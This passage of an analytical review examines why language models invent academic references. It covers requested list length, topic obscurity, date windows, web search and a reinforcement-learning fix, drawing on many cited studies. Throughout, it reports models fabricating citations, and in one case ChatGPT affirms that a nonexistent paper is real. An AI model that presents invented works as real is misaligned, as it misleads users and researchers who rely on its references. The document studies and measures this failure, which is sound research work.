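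Naser's citations show a much weaker pattern. Those that the databases confirmed averaged 11.7 years old, and those that failed averaged 10.5. However, half of the prompts that relied on memory specified 2020 to 2025, so the models had less freedom over dates. A recent date is a reason to check a reference sooner, but by itself it is poor evidence that the work is invented.

### The requirement to cite at all

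All of these experiments require the model to provide references. Without that requirement, a model could avoid inventing any by not citing anything.

Naser included a control condition to see whether models would cite works without being asked, but the control prompt told them not to cite specific papers, authors or references. The models explained the same topics in 3,030 answers, and software found no formal citations in any of them. Naser concludes that the request for citations causes the fabrication. The result shows that the models followed the instruction, but not whether they would have cited anything, real or invented, if the prompt had said nothing about references.

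Davis and Mahmoud (2026), in *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, compared prompts with stricter and looser citation requirements on newer systems. They generated 36 academic-style documents with Gemini 3, ChatGPT 5.1, ChatGPT 4o and Microsoft 365 Copilot, and checked the references automatically against Crossref, OpenAlex and arXiv. Documents generated under stricter requirements had higher rates of "invalid or inconsistent" references. Prompts without such requirements led more often to unsupported claims about concepts than to fabricated citations.

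Thirty-six documents across four systems average only nine per system, so a few unusual documents could affect the comparison. The phrase "invalid or inconsistent" also seems to cover both invented works and real ones with conflicting details. The PMID results show that demanding more detail can produce many more errors in real references without any increase in inventions. The association Davis and Mahmoud report is therefore weaker evidence about the invented share than the date-window experiment, which kept the number of references the same and used software to separate probable fabrications from uncertain matches.

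Their finding about unsupported claims is a reason not to judge a prompt only by how many references it leads a model to invent. A document with no references contains no invented ones, but its claims may still be false, and readers have no cited sources to check.

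## What happens when a long list is requested on a narrow topic?

If models invent references because they run out of works they can recall, requesting a long list should increase invention more on a narrow topic than on a broad one. No published experiment appears to have tested this directly by requesting both short and long lists on topics with small literatures and topics with large ones. The best evidence is limited and comes from experiments with other aims.

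### What the claim predicts

A longer list won't always raise the invented share more on a narrow topic than on a broad one, because the share on the narrow topic may already be high. The table applies the sudden version of the recallable-works model, in which a language model lists every work it can recall and invents the rest.

| Recallable works (M) | Invented in a list of 10 | Invented in a list of 30 | Rise in invented share |
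|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 6 (60%) | 26 (87%) | 27 points |
| 10 | 0 (0%) | 20 (67%) | 67 points |
| 25 | 0 (0%) | 5 (17%) | 17 points |
| 40 | 0 (0%) | 0 (0%) | none |

The share of invented entries rises most when the model can recall about as many works as the shorter list requires. Of the twenty added entries, all are invented when M is 4 or 10, five when M is 25, and none when M is 40.

The claim is therefore that accuracy falls faster down the list when the topic is narrow. In the gradual version of the model, the chance that an entry is real falls from 80% for the first entry to 11% for the tenth when M = 4, but only from 98% to 78% when M = 40. If topic and length acted independently, accuracy would fall equally fast on both topics, and shortening a list would help no more on an obscure topic than on a familiar one.

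In an experiment with ordinary prose, requested length and type of subject had a joint effect on accuracy when measured in percentage points, but almost none in proportional terms. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* had GPT-4o write about 183 people, some famous and some obscure, and 140 other subjects, such as the Hendra virus. As the requested length rose from 100 to 500 words, the share of correct statements fell from 94.5% to 90.5% for the people and from 98.1% to 96.9% for the other subjects. The drop was more than three times as large for the people, about whom GPT-4o seems to have learned less. But the error rate grew by a similar factor in both groups, from 5.5% to 9.5% for the people and from 1.9% to 3.1% for the other subjects.

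### Two reviews with thirteen real works each

GPT-4o's reviews of digital treatments for three psychiatric disorders illustrate the claim well if we count real works instead of comparing percentages. The table uses the counts that Linardon and colleagues published, and the last column shows each review's length divided by its number of references.

| Digital treatments for | References | Real | Invented | Invented share | Words per reference |
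|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Major depression | 33 | 30 | 3 | 9% | 35 |
| Binge eating disorder | 24 | 13 | 11 | 46% | 46 |
| Body dysmorphic disorder | 17 | 13 | 4 | 24% | 73 |

The reviews of binge eating disorder and body dysmorphic disorder each cite thirteen real works. All seven of the additional references in the binge eating review are invented, so its invented share is almost twice as high. If GPT-4o had given the 20 references the prompt required for body dysmorphic disorder, without citing any more real works, the invented share would have been 35%. The shorter list may explain why body dysmorphic disorder, the more obscure of the two, had the lower rate.

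Still, each row is a single review, and GPT-4o chose the length of each list. It may have stopped at 17 partly because it could recall few works. It may also have been able to recall more than 13 real works, since its general review of body dysmorphic disorder cited 21.

The last column suggests that GPT-4o adjusted somewhat to the topic. It cited less often as the disorders became more obscure, although the review of body dysmorphic disorder was the longest of the three. In the general reviews, however, it cited a work every 37 to 40 words for all three disorders.

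### A longer list with a date window

In the closest thing to a controlled test, Zhao, Tang and Qian combined their survey task with a date window. Like a narrow topic, a date window reduces the number of works a model can use, though it doesn't narrow the topic itself. The table shows the share of references that the software confirmed to exist.

| Model | Any date, 5 → 8 requested | Date window, 5 → 8 requested |
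|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet | 38.1% → 47.5% | 11.9% → 10.6% |
| GPT-4o | 23.5% → 20.3% | 1.9% → 0.5% |
| LLaMA 3.1-8B | 6.8% → 3.8% | 1.1% → 0.8% |
| Qwen 2.5-14B | 9.0% → 2.0% | 1.4% → 0.1% |

Claude Sonnet's results fit the claim. Without a date window, its longer survey answers contained 1.9 more existing works per answer than its five-reference answers. With the window, the longer answers contained 2.6 more references but only 0.2 more existing works. About 63% of the additional references existed when any date was allowed, compared with 8% when dates were restricted.

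Requesting a survey with eight references raised Claude Sonnet's existing share by 9.4 percentage points without the window and lowered it by 1.3 points with the window. Chance alone probably doesn't explain the 10.7-point difference between these effects, which has a rough margin of error of 8 points either way if the four published rates are treated as independent.

The other models' results are less informative, because these models already gave so few real references that the number could hardly fall. Qwen gave about 1,090 references in the combined condition, and the software confirmed roughly one of them. GPT-4o's confirmed references fell from about 14 to about five.

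The combined condition also told the models not to claim access to memorized training documents. By itself, this instruction lowered Claude Sonnet's existing share by 3.2 points. If it had the same effect in the combined condition, it would account for almost a third of the 10.7-point difference, and the rest could plausibly be due to chance.

The survey task is a bigger problem for the comparison, because a window of recent years excludes most of the well-known papers that a model could otherwise cite in a survey. The date window may have cancelled the advantage of a broader task, regardless of list length. Requesting five and eight references for the same task, each with and without a date window, would separate the effect of the window from the effect of list length.

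### Data that could test the claim

Chen and colleagues' data could provide a better test, since their nine models produced lists of 5, 10 and 15 references on all fifty topics. Each topic has 360 references in the shortest lists and 1,080 in the longest. Chen and colleagues average their main results over the topics, but they could instead rank the topics by accuracy in the short lists and compare how much accuracy falls for each topic in the long ones.

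In such an analysis, some topics would do well in the short lists partly by luck, and their accuracy would fall in the long lists even if length had no effect. Researchers could reduce this problem by ranking the topics on results from four citation styles and measuring the fall in accuracy in the other four.

The analysis would show whether requesting a longer list does more harm on topics where these models recall few papers. It couldn't show what happens on topics that researchers have barely studied, because subjects such as cloud computing and malware analysis have thousands of papers. The models ran short of papers they could recall, even though far more than fifteen existed on every topic. Testing barely studied topics requires ones with perhaps ten or twenty eligible works, where even a model that recalled all of them couldn't fill a long list.

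Xu and colleagues also requested every list length in every area of computer science. But their areas are even broader, and the example papers in their prompts would make any comparison between areas less clear.

### Do models stop short?

A long request does no harm if the model stops when it runs out of real works. GPT-4o gave only 17 references on body dysmorphic disorder, but it may not have stopped for that reason, because its reviews were also shorter than requested. All six, including those on depression, had between 1,096 and 1,326 words instead of the requested 2,000 or so. Stopping early doesn't guarantee accuracy either. GPT-3.5 sometimes gave fewer sources than Walters and Wilder required, yet it fabricated more than half of its citations.

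In Zhao, Tang and Qian's experiment, the models gave nearly as many references as requested, averaging between 7.3 and 8.0 per answer in the survey condition and between 7.4 and 8.0 in the combined condition. Adding the date window and the non-disclosure instruction reduced the number of existing works Claude Sonnet cited from 3.8 to 0.8 per answer, but its lists shrank only from 8.0 to 7.6 references. LLaMA's and Qwen's lists became slightly longer.

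Naser's audit seems to offer a counterexample. Two OpenAI models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5-nano, returned 3,555 and 3,293 citations, less than half as many as most of the other eight. They also had the lowest shares of invented citations at the strict cut-off, 11.4% and 23.3%.

This evidence looks much weaker given the number of prompts. Each model gave 1,212 answers outside the control condition. According to the published design, half of the prompts required at least eight papers from memory, and half required exactly five from a supplied list. A model that followed its instructions would therefore average at least 6.5 citations per answer. GPT-5-mini averaged 2.9 and GPT-5-nano 2.7, while the other eight models averaged almost exactly 6.5.

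Uncertainty about the literature can't easily explain such low numbers, because choosing five papers from a list doesn't require remembering any. If GPT-5-mini did choose five every time, 3,030 of its 3,555 citations came from the lists and only 525 came from memory. If all the listed papers also passed the check, its 406 failures were all among those 525, a failure rate of 77%.

That is only one possibility, and GPT-5-nano can't have behaved the same way. It had 767 failures, but if it had chosen five items from every list, only 263 citations would have come from memory. Some answers may have been empty, cut off or unreadable to Naser's software. Without separate results for the memory prompts, the two GPT-5 models' low shares of invented citations are poor evidence that they stop when they run out of real works.

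GPT-5-nano's advantage also depends on the cut-off. When near matches count as real, it invented 17.8% of its citations, a larger share than three models that gave more than twice as many citations. One of them, Llama 4 Maverick, invented 11.8%.

### Is fabrication "prompt-induced"?

Naser calls fabrication "prompt-induced" because the models gave no citations in the control condition, where the prompts forbade them. The software that checked these answers also used a stricter definition of a citation than the software for the other conditions. It counted a citation only if it found at least two of three features: a recognizable author and year, the name of a journal or conference, and a DOI or volume and page numbers. An answer that credited an idea to "Smith and Lee (2019)" and gave no other details would have been counted as having no citations.

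A request for references gives a model the opportunity to invent them, and the wording of the request affects how many it invents, as the date windows show. "Prompt-induced" is accurate in that limited sense, but it is misleading if it suggests that the prompt is the whole cause, because the model and topic also strongly affect how often this happens. Naser's models received identical prompts, yet the share of references they invented differed by a factor of five. Between two versions of Anthropic's small model, Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, the share rose from 48.8% to 56.8%.

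### Changing the request

The obvious remedy is to let the model give fewer references, for example by asking for "up to ten" instead of "ten". No experiment appears to have compared the two requests. Asking for "up to ten" removes the conflict between a minimum number and an instruction to cite only real papers. But it may not help much, because the models in the trivia experiments by Ivgi and colleagues kept inventing answers even when the prompt didn't specify a number.

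Some indirect evidence supports splitting a long request into several smaller ones. In the biography experiment, GPT-4o wrote either 400 words about one part of a person's life or 200 words about each of two parts. The researchers combined the answers so that both versions covered the same parts at the same total length. Splitting the text between two parts raised the share of correct statements by 2.3 to 2.9 percentage points, for example from 86.0% to 88.3% for early life and career.

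Further tests supported the idea that GPT-4o was running out of facts it knew well. Its accuracy on a person's career stayed near 92.5% whether about 100 or 400 words on another subject came first. The researchers also replaced a fact in the opening sentence of each biography with a false one, and the rest of the text was about as accurate as before (91.2%, compared with 90.8%).

Nobody seems to have tested whether splitting a long request for references into shorter ones reduces invented citations. A request for twenty papers on depression could become four requests for five papers each, on causes, drugs, psychotherapy and prevention. This should help if the model can recall different papers for each part. On a very narrow topic, the parts may share the same few papers, so the model would have to repeat them or invent others.

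A user could also request three references, check them, and ask for more only while most of them are real. The number of references would then depend on what the model can recall rather than on a guess made beforehand. This procedure is untested too, and the order of a model's answers might be less helpful on an obscure topic than the recallable-works model predicts.

Better evidence supports repeating a request and keeping only the titles that recur. Naser found that 88.9% of recurring citations matched a real work. This method can shorten the list without relying on the model to stop. Naser doesn't report separate results for narrow topics, where the method might leave very few titles.

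Asking models to check references looks much less promising. Xu and colleagues gave thirteen models 100 references drawn from their analysis of published papers, half valid and half invalid. The models judged 38% correctly on average, even with web search available. Random guessing would have scored about 50%, so these references may have been unusually misleading. The models also didn't write the references they judged, so the result may not apply to a model checking its own list.

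### Training a model to cite real works

Another option is to train the model to invent fewer references. Goyal, in *Reducing Citation Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, tried this in a student project at Stanford with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model from Meta. The method was reinforcement learning, in which a model writes several answers to each question and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. Software looked up every reference in Crossref and OpenAlex and scored the answer:

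reward = (verified − 2 × unverified) / total references − 0.1 × share of sentences without a citation

An answer with no references scored −1. Goyal trained the model on questions about COVID-19 and tested it on 40 other medical questions, with four answers to each.

The share of references that failed the check fell from 85.5% to 76.7% at the best point in training, even though the average number of references per answer rose from 7.2 to 7.7. Verified references rose from 168 to 287 across the 160 answers, or from about 1.1 to 1.8 per answer. Unverified references fell only from 6.2 to 5.9 per answer, so almost all of the improvement came from adding references that passed.

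The model could have earned a higher reward by citing fewer references. Its average reward was −1.56 before training and −1.31 at its best, while an answer with no references would have scored −1 and one with a single verified reference at least 0.9. A reward that favours short lists therefore doesn't automatically produce them. One guess is that the model never learned to write such short lists because it rarely produced them during training, which would have left few high-scoring examples to reinforce.

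Some of the improvement may come from leaving out DOIs rather than from better recall. Goyal's software could reject a reference because its DOI belonged to a different paper, even if the cited paper existed. During training, the share of references with a DOI fell from 54% to 14%, a drop of about 450 references. If about a quarter of those were real papers that would otherwise have had wrong DOIs, leaving out the DOIs could explain all 119 additional verified references. Checking both sets of answers again with the DOIs removed would help show whether this happened.

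Model size mattered at least as much as training. The untrained 70-billion-parameter version of the same model had a failure rate of 68.5%, lower than the small model's rate after training. We'd expect this if the main limit is how many works a model can recall.

Goyal didn't train the model to decline when it couldn't recall a suitable paper. He mentions work by Wei and co-authors (2025), who reduced false answers to short factual questions by giving different rewards for correct answers, wrong answers and declining to answer. No one has tested whether this would cut a bibliography short at the right point.

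Training a model to cite real works can also make its references less relevant on a narrow topic. When asked how cannabidiol, a compound from cannabis, affects liver enzymes, the untrained model cited a study on that subject. The trained model instead cited better-known research on cannabidiol for anxiety, epilepsy and schizophrenia. Goyal attributes this to a reward that checks whether papers exist but not whether they are relevant. The trained model's score by that standard still fell on this question, and by more than on any other.

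## Does web search remove the effect?

A chatbot with web search can look works up instead of recalling them, so it should matter less if it can recall only a few. But search-enabled systems still invent references in tests, and a search on a very narrow topic may return little. No published test appears to show how the topic or the number of references requested changes the share that are invented when search is on.

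### From recall to retrieval

When a chatbot searches the web, the model writes one or more queries. A search engine returns a list of pages, and the software adds their titles, addresses and extracts to the text the model is working from. The model may open some of the pages or search again. When it writes its answer, it can copy titles and DOIs from that text.

With web search, M in the recallable-works model becomes the number of suitable works the search returns. This could help a lot in a field such as structural engineering, which has a large literature that models recall poorly. Search helps less when the literature is small. If only eight works meet the user's conditions, even a perfect search finds only eight, so a model asked for twenty can't honestly list that many.

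The model could stop at eight works. If it fills the list anyway, it can repeat some of the eight, add works on neighbouring subjects, attach real works to claims they don't support, or write the remaining references from memory. Only the last of these is likely to produce invented references. If a system repeated each work two or three times, none of its references would be invented, but the user would still have only eight works.

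Some academic search tools prevent the model from writing references from memory. In one design Tay describes, the database gives every passage an identifier, and the model writes only that identifier where a citation belongs. Ordinary software then checks that the identifier matches a passage the search returned, and replaces it with the full reference from the database. The model never writes a title or an author's name, so it can't invent one. This works for a fixed collection of documents, but Tay points out that a chatbot searching the open web can't easily do the same.

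The design doesn't stop a model from citing a real work for a claim the work doesn't support. *Cited but Not Verified* (2026) tested 14 models as research agents, systems that run many searches and write a long report with citations. Their links mostly worked and led to relevant pages, but the pages often didn't support the claims. As the agents searched more, the pages supported a smaller share of the claims, while the links stayed just as good. A shortage of sources is one possible cause, but a claim can also lose its citation when one part of the system passes text to another. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) separates these claims from claims that no source supports.

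### Forty-five references on open fractures

For *Accuracy, Relevance, and Redundancy of ChatGPT-5.3 References in Open Fracture Management*, Kutluay and Kondil (2026) asked ChatGPT-5.3 in March 2026 to describe the treatment of open fractures, in which the broken bone is exposed through a wound. It organised its answer into 15 topics, from antibiotics to compartment syndrome. They then asked for three PubMed-indexed references on each topic and checked all 45 by hand.

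Web search was switched on, but the recorded output doesn't show whether ChatGPT used it. The errors suggest that it wrote at least some references from memory, since a system copying from PubMed should rarely give a paper the wrong identifier. Several landmark papers had recognisable titles but wrong identifiers, and one well-known review had the PubMed number of an unrelated article in another field.

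ChatGPT listed one review article under eight of the 15 topics. The table shows the results for all 45 references and for the 36 different sources among them. Some counts in the right-hand column are derived from the published scores.

| Result | All 45 references | 36 different sources |
|---|---|---|
| Fully accurate | 11 (24%) | 4 (11%) |
| Real, with errors | 19 (42%) | 19 (53%) |
| Unverifiable | 15 (33%) | 13 (36%) |

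The reference to the repeated review was fully accurate every time, so it made up eight of the 11 accurate references. Repeating a correct reference can raise a list's accuracy without adding a new work. For example, a list with two correct references and eight wrong ones is 20% accurate, and repeating one of the correct references five more times raises this to 47%.

A human author might reasonably cite one broad review in eight places, but the bibliography would list it only once. Counting each source once is therefore the fairer measure of how much of the literature ChatGPT could cite correctly. Counting this way changes the unverifiable share much less, from 33% to 36%.

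That share also isn't exactly the share of invented references, because Kutluay and Kondil classed books and guidelines as unverifiable too. This may explain why initial trauma assessment tied for the lowest score despite its enormous literature, since a standard source on it is a course manual. All 30 references they could match to a real article were relevant to their topics, so ChatGPT doesn't seem to have filled the list with off-topic papers.

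Kutluay and Kondil suggest that ChatGPT reused the review where it had little else to cite. In the eight topics where ChatGPT cited the review, the other references earned 9 of 32 possible points for accuracy, compared with 16 of 42 in the remaining seven topics. The difference fits this explanation, but it comes from a single conversation and could easily be chance. The prompt also required three references for every topic, so we can't tell whether a smaller quota would have led to fewer repeated or invented references.

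### Obscure papers are still harder

Even with web search, models write more accurate references for famous papers than for lesser-known ones. In *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) gave three search-enabled models the title and first author of 931 real papers and asked for a full reference to each. The table shows the share of details, such as the year or DOI, that each model got right.

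| Model | Highly cited papers | Rarely cited papers | Papers from 2025–2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 91.7% | 81.4% | 56.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 93.4% | 77.8% | 54.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93.1% | 86.8% | 83.4% |

The models searched for 97% of the papers overall, so skipped searches alone don't explain why they did worse on recent papers. Rao and Callison-Burch conclude that models rely heavily on memory even when they can search. Memory plays some part, since GPT-5 didn't search for 12% of the highly cited papers.

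But famous papers also have more web pages to copy from, and one of the paper's checks supports this explanation. GPT-5's accuracy on AI papers fell from 59.7% for those published in 2025 to 34.6% for those from 2026. Its training data ended in October 2024, so it included neither group. The 2026 papers were probably harder to find online. Gemini's much smaller decline suggests that a good search tool can close most of the gap.

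Every prompt named a real paper, so these results concern erroneous references to real papers. They show that obscurity can still cause errors after a search, but not how often a model would invent a paper if it had to choose the works itself.

Pastucha, Skarżyński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference Accuracy in Large Language Model Chatbots*, did let chatbots choose. They asked six versions of ChatGPT and Gemini for papers on 25 sets of guidelines in ear, nose and throat medicine, repeating each request on three days. The two versions with web search were the most accurate, but even the better one, ChatGPT-4.1, got only 51% of its references right. Most of the wrong references had faulty details, such as a bad DOI or an extra author.

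Only the oldest model, ChatGPT-4.0, did significantly better on topics whose main guideline had more citations. The newer models showed no significant effect with or without search, so the study doesn't show that search removes the effect of obscurity. All 25 guidelines also had at least 100 citations, so none of the topics were obscure. The study can't show an effect of list length, because the prompt didn't specify a number of references and the chatbots averaged only about four per answer.

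### Long answers from research agents

Research agents cite many sources, so they might seem a natural test of list length. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) checked the links in ten systems' answers to 100 questions. They counted a link as hallucinated if it didn't work and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, had no copy of it. By this measure, each system invented between 3% and 13% of its links. The true figures could be lower, because some real pages disappear before the archive saves them.

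The number of links doesn't predict this rate well. Google's research agent, based on Gemini 2.5 Pro, gave about 113 links per answer, and 13.3% counted as hallucinated. OpenAI's agent gave about 41, with a rate of 3.5%, while a search version of GPT-4o gave about four, with a rate of 8.8%. This comparison is between different systems, and users didn't set the number of links, so it doesn't show what would happen if a user asked the same system for more.

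Rao and colleagues also compared 32 fields, using three other search-enabled models. The share of broken links ranged from 5.4% in business to 11.4% in theology. This range is weak evidence that a narrow topic leads models to invent more citations. The links came from the search tools' own records of their sources, so a broken one is more likely to be an outdated page than something the model made up. Medicine, which has a vast literature, was also one of the worst fields.

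Comparing separate studies also doesn't show whether web search removes the effect. *Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* found that 7.1% of 2,736 references on orthopaedic recommendations were fabricated. *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models* reports 27% for GPT and 50% for Grok in neurocritical care, a much smaller specialty. The difference could reflect the topics, but the studies' questions also differed, and overall rates don't isolate the effect of search.

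Xu and colleagues came closest to the missing experiment, but their published rates for each list length combine answers with and without search. Davis and Mahmoud tested newer systems, but varied the citation requirements instead of the topic or the number of references. None of these studies covers the flagship models released since the summer of 2026. The effect of topic and list length with search on is therefore unmeasured, and we can't infer its size from the closed-book results.

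### Invented references in the search results

A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat an invented reference that someone has already published. Tay explains how Google Scholar can make such references look real. Google Scholar takes the references from the papers it indexes and tries to match each one to a known work. When it finds no match, it may create a record from the reference alone, labelled "CITATION". Many of these records describe real books or reports that Google Scholar hasn't indexed, but others describe works that don't exist, and both kinds collect citation counts.

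Google Scholar blocks most automated visitors, so a chatbot will rarely see the record itself. It can still find copies of the reference in library catalogues, reference managers and the papers that cite it. Tay asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find a paper that he knew didn't exist. It answered that the paper was real and linked to a journal's web page that only cited it. The paid version sometimes recognised the fake, depending on how Tay worded the question.

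Tay tested checking one reference rather than compiling a list, and didn't measure how often chatbots pick up such references unprompted. These references do seem to be becoming more common. Zhao and colleagues found a steep rise since 2024 in references that match no real publication but already appear in Google Scholar as citations in other papers.

A reference copied this way is still fabricated, but the model didn't make it up to fill a gap in its memory. Such references might do the most harm on narrow topics, where the search results contain fewer real works, but nobody appears to have tested this. Tools that search OpenAlex or Semantic Scholar should be safer, since Tay finds that these databases don't seem to create records for unmatched references.

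### What published papers can't show

Zhao and colleagues audited published papers and preprints, so their figures reflect real use, presumably including plenty of web searches. They estimated that in August 2025, 1.91% of references were hallucinated on SSRN, a preprint server used mainly by social scientists, compared with 0.39% on arXiv and 0.27% in PubMed Central's journal articles. The fields with the highest rates were the social sciences and computer science.

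These differences needn't mean that models know less about the social sciences. Researchers in some fields use chatbots more than others, and the audit found higher rates in the arXiv subfields where more of the writing seemed to involve AI (a correlation of 0.44). The rate in a field is roughly a product of three things:

rate = share of references taken from chatbots × invented share of those references × share of inventions that authors fail to remove

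Suppose authors in one field take 2% of their references from chatbots, 20% of those are invented, and half of the invented ones survive checking. Invented references then make up 0.2% of the field's published references. In another field, authors take 10% from chatbots, only 4% of those are invented, and half again survive, which also gives 0.2%. The published rates are the same, although the chatbots invented references five times as often in the first field.

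The length of a paper's reference list is also a poor guide to how many references the author requested from a chatbot. An author with 80 references might have asked for five at a time, asked for a hundred and deleted most of them, or used a chatbot for only three. Zhao and colleagues use list length only to choose similar papers for comparison, and report no effect of length on invention. A study of real use would need authors' chat logs, including what they asked for and whether the chatbot searched the web.
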